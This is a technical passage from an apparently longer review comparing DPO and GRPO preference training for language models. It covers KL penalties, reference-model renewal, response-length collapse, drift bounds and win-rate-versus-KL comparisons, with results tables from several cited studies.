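$$r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is never negative, and over fresh samples it averages to the reverse KL for the next token, the divergence that *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes as typical for GRPO. But if the sampled tokens stay fixed during differentiation, its gradient is $(1-r)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to the gradient of the forward KL. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model, so the difference matters only after the policy has moved some distance from it.

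Some versions of GRPO have no KL penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO removes it, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares its own method with GRPO's clipped term alone. These versions still use clipping, which Mroueh and colleagues describe as a loose form of a KL limit. But clipping limits change relative to a snapshot of the policy that is replaced with every batch, so it slows the policy's movement without keeping it close to the starting model. For example, a token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch is about six times as probable after ten batches.

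Dropping the KL penalty can hurt training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error grew during training. The models were trained from scratch, so in the runs that used it, the penalty measured distance from the latest snapshot rather than from a pretrained model. The result supports limiting each step when a run reuses its data, but it is weaker evidence for keeping a language model close to its starting point.

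### The settings in Meta's experiment

Lanchantin and colleagues list these settings for their main runs. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ throughout.

| Task and method | $\beta$ | Reference model | Adam's $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, offline DPO | 0.1 | Fixed | $10^{-4}$ |
| Mathematics, semi-online and online DPO | 0.1 | Renewed | $10^{-4}$ |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 0.001 | Fixed | $10^{-4}$ |
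| Instruction following, all DPO runs | 0.01 | Fixed | $10^{-8}$ |
| Instruction following, GRPO | 0.001 | Fixed | $10^{-8}$ |

DPO's $\beta$ was a hundred times GRPO's on mathematics and ten times GRPO's on instruction following. These ratios can't be used to compare how constrained the two methods were, because the two coefficients have different units.

GRPO's KL penalty of 0.001 isn't directly comparable across its two rows, because the advantages are on different scales. On mathematics, they lie between −1 and 1. On instruction following, they are differences between raw reward-model scores, so the same penalty is weaker relative to the advantages if those scores vary by several points.

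In the DPO runs on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generating model. In their diagram of online training, the generating model receives the current parameters at every step, and each step starts by generating responses. If the reference model receives the same parameters at the same moment, it is identical to the policy when the DPO update is computed. They don't specify this timing for the reference model, but it is the natural reading.

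Under that reading, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of exactly ½, so DPO's gradient for a prompt points in the same average direction as GRPO's. Online DPO on mathematics would then have had no anchor to the starting model, and its $\beta$ of 0.1 would only have scaled the gradient, by a factor of $\beta/2 = 0.05$. This consequence is an inference from the settings, which Lanchantin and colleagues did not test.

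GRPO had only a very weak penalty for moving away from its reference model. The near tie in accuracy on mathematics therefore comes from two runs that compared correct and incorrect fresh responses in much the same way, with little constraint on how far either model could move. It is good evidence that pairing responses does little harm to accuracy. It is weaker evidence about DPO in its usual form, which has a fixed reference model and gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

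If the reference model lagged one update behind the policy, the weight would still be close to ½, because one update at this learning rate changes the policy very little. In the semi-online runs, the reference model could be up to 9 or 99 updates old, so the weight could move further from ½.

Updating the reference model loosens the KL constraint, even if the updates are infrequent. In the closed-form solution from which DPO is derived, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the next reference model, the second round's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is still the original reference model. After $k$ rounds that each reach their optimum, the result is the same as one round with $\beta/k$, so ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ allow as much drift as one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

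### Why the size of the gradient still matters

If $\beta$ only scales online DPO's gradient, Adam would normally cancel most of $\beta$'s effect, but the large Adam $\epsilon$ in the mathematics runs prevents this.

The GRPO formula in Meta's paper sums over the group. With four of eight responses correct, it puts a weight of 2 on the difference between the average correct and incorrect gradients, while online DPO's weight is 0.05, so GRPO's gradient is 40 times as long. If GRPO's gradient for some parameter is $10^{-4}$ and DPO's is $2.5\times10^{-6}$, Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ takes 0.5 of a full step for GRPO and 0.024 for DPO. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, both steps would be almost full-sized. If the gradients are a thousand times larger, both steps are nearly full-sized even with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$.

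The paper doesn't report gradient sizes, so it's unclear which case applies. Its gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient with an overall length above 1, could also reduce the difference. Still, the two mathematics runs may have moved at different speeds despite equal learning rates. Changing DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 in this setup might also slow learning, which someone could mistake for a tighter constraint.

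### Shorter and shorter responses

Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during training on mathematics because online DPO tended to fail with a fixed one. When it failed, the responses became very short and validation reward fell. Faster training also made this failure more likely.

They suspect the distribution of response lengths, which had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones. Early in training, the shorter responses were more often correct, so preferred responses tended to be short. In an unstable run, the model could exploit this by writing shorter and shorter responses. In stable runs, responses gradually grew longer.

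That explains why short responses had an advantage, but not why a fixed reference model made the problem worse. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't examine, follows from the DPO loss. On fresh responses, $h_\theta$ is positive on average and adds up over the tokens, so it tends to be larger for long responses. If the policy has drifted by 0.02 per token, $h_\theta$ is about 4 for a response of 200 tokens and about 20 for one of 1,000 tokens.

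| Preferred response | Weight, fixed reference, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, fixed reference, $\beta = 0.01$ | Weight, reference equal to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short one | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The long one | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With a fixed reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that favors the short response has about five times the weight of a pair that favors the long one. Renewing the reference model removes this bias, and using a smaller $\beta$ almost removes it.

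The other runs in the paper are consistent with this explanation. Training on instruction following and joint training on mathematics and chat both used a fixed reference model with $\beta = 0.01$. Responses grew longer in instruction following, though the reward model's bias towards long answers would also lengthen them. The jointly trained model still did well on mathematics, so online DPO on mathematics does not always require renewing the reference model. A mathematics-only run with these settings would test the explanation directly.

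### Renewing the reference model on fresh data

In *BPO*, Xu and colleagues separated the effect of the reference model from that of the age of the data, which had changed together in Meta's mathematics runs. They trained Gemma-2B on new pairs at every update with $\beta = 0.1$, using either a fixed reference model or one renewed before each update. The table gives win rates against human-written texts, averaged over three runs.

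| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO, fixed reference | Online DPO, renewed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpfulness | 82.2% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Harmlessness | 77.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% |

On summarization, fresh data added 5.2 points and renewing the reference model added another 12.3. On harmlessness, fresh data added 19.4 points and renewing the reference model added only a further 0.8. The share of online DPO's gain that comes from fresh data therefore varies widely by task, and researchers who change both at once can mistake a gain from renewing the reference model for a gain from fresh data.

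When Xu and colleagues collected new pairs and replaced the reference model just once, halfway through training, the summarization model reached 80.2%. It reached 77.2% when they collected new pairs at every update but kept the reference model fixed. On helpfulness, the single renewal did slightly worse, with 89.1% against 90.6%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the policy should stay close to the model that generated its data. To check whether a better reference model explains the gain, they also tried a fixed one already trained to convergence, which did worse than renewal. But renewal may also help simply because it loosens the KL constraint, and this control doesn't rule that out. By the calculation above, repeated renewal works like a much smaller $\beta$, and every run in the study used 0.1. Online DPO with a fixed reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.001 might have closed much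 of the gap.

This explanation is more worrying because the same reward model labeled the training pairs and scored the finished models. A policy that drifted far enough to exploit the reward model's errors would have scored higher as a result. The study reports no independent measure of quality alongside these win rates.

Renewing the reference model also made training less stable for Xu and colleagues, the opposite of Meta's experience. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. With a single adapter, the renewed runs deteriorated early. Using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference model didn't help, but training five adapters together and merging them did. Their learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, fifty times Meta's, though rates for adapters and whole models aren't directly comparable. Large steps may be riskier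 with renewal because the weight stays at ½ instead of shrinking as the pairs separate. In Meta's setup, the length bias of a fixed reference model may have been the greater danger.

### Why offline DPO may not control drift

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that offline DPO is not guaranteed to keep the policy near the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. The DPO loss uses the reference model only on responses in the dataset, while the reverse KL depends on the responses that the policy generates.

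Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for those two that are both too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, each response then has $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which never appears in the data. Since the reference model gives that response a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the first two responses' rewards.

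A real language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so its KL divergence would be large instead of infinite. With fresh pairs, the third response would soon get a label.

For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues prove an upper limit on drift. If the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that best solves the penalized objective satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}] \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

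With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. With $\beta = 0.001$, which Meta used for GRPO, the limit is 2,000, which restricts almost nothing. GRPO without a penalty has no such limit. The theorem therefore favors online reinforcement learning with a substantial KL penalty, which isn't how people usually run GRPO on mathematics. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also obtains a guarantee for DPO, but only by assuming that the reward implied by the policy is bounded, which excludes the kind of drift in the counterexample.

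Song and colleagues then tested a remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on the same stored pairs as offline DPO, but also samples new, unlabeled responses from the policy and uses them to penalize the reverse KL. The researchers trained two Pythia models to summarize posts, with three runs each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
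|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even the smaller DPO model had drifted by at least 0.85 per token on average. When training continued for five passes through the data, DPO drifted much further than HyPO.

HyPO's new samples improved the model by keeping it closer to its reference, even though no judge scored them and they carried no information about which summaries were better. The same effect may explain part of the gain from online training in other experiments, when the run has a working KL penalty. Comparing HyPO with offline DPO at several larger values of $\beta$ would show whether the new samples were essential or whether DPO was just too loosely constrained.

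The benefit was smaller on chat. When the researchers trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model.

### Comparing models at equal KL

The same $\beta$ can constrain two methods differently, so a fair comparison has to measure how far each policy drifts from its reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes it as customary to compare alignment methods by their win rate at a given KL divergence. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) plotted win rate against KL divergence for several offline losses, and Tang and colleagues used such plots to compare online with offline training.

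To draw the curves for DPO and GRPO, an experimenter would save checkpoints throughout each run, ideally at several values of $\beta$. Each checkpoint would generate new responses to the same held-out prompts. The average log-ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the starting model's, taken over these responses, estimates the KL divergence, and a judge not used in training scores the quality of the responses. Drift has to be measured from the starting model for both methods, because drift from a reference model that is replaced at every update would always be close to zero.

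If GRPO's curve lies above DPO's, GRPO gets more quality from the same amount of drift. If the two curves coincide and GRPO's final checkpoint is further along, a longer DPO run or a looser constraint would probably close the gap. Final scores alone can't distinguish these cases unless one model is both better and closer to the starting model, as HyPO was.

No published comparison of DPO and GRPO from 2025 or 2026 seems to plot reward against measured KL. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report KL, so their chat results can't show whether online DPO had the better loss function or had just drifted further from the reference model.

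Equal KL isn't a perfect standard either. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a model that learns to write longer answers has a larger KL at the same drift per token. On chat, where Meta's responses grew longer, an experimenter would also need to check length. On mathematics, someone who only wants correct answers may not mind a larger KL, and the curve is more useful for checking whether one run has trained further than the other.
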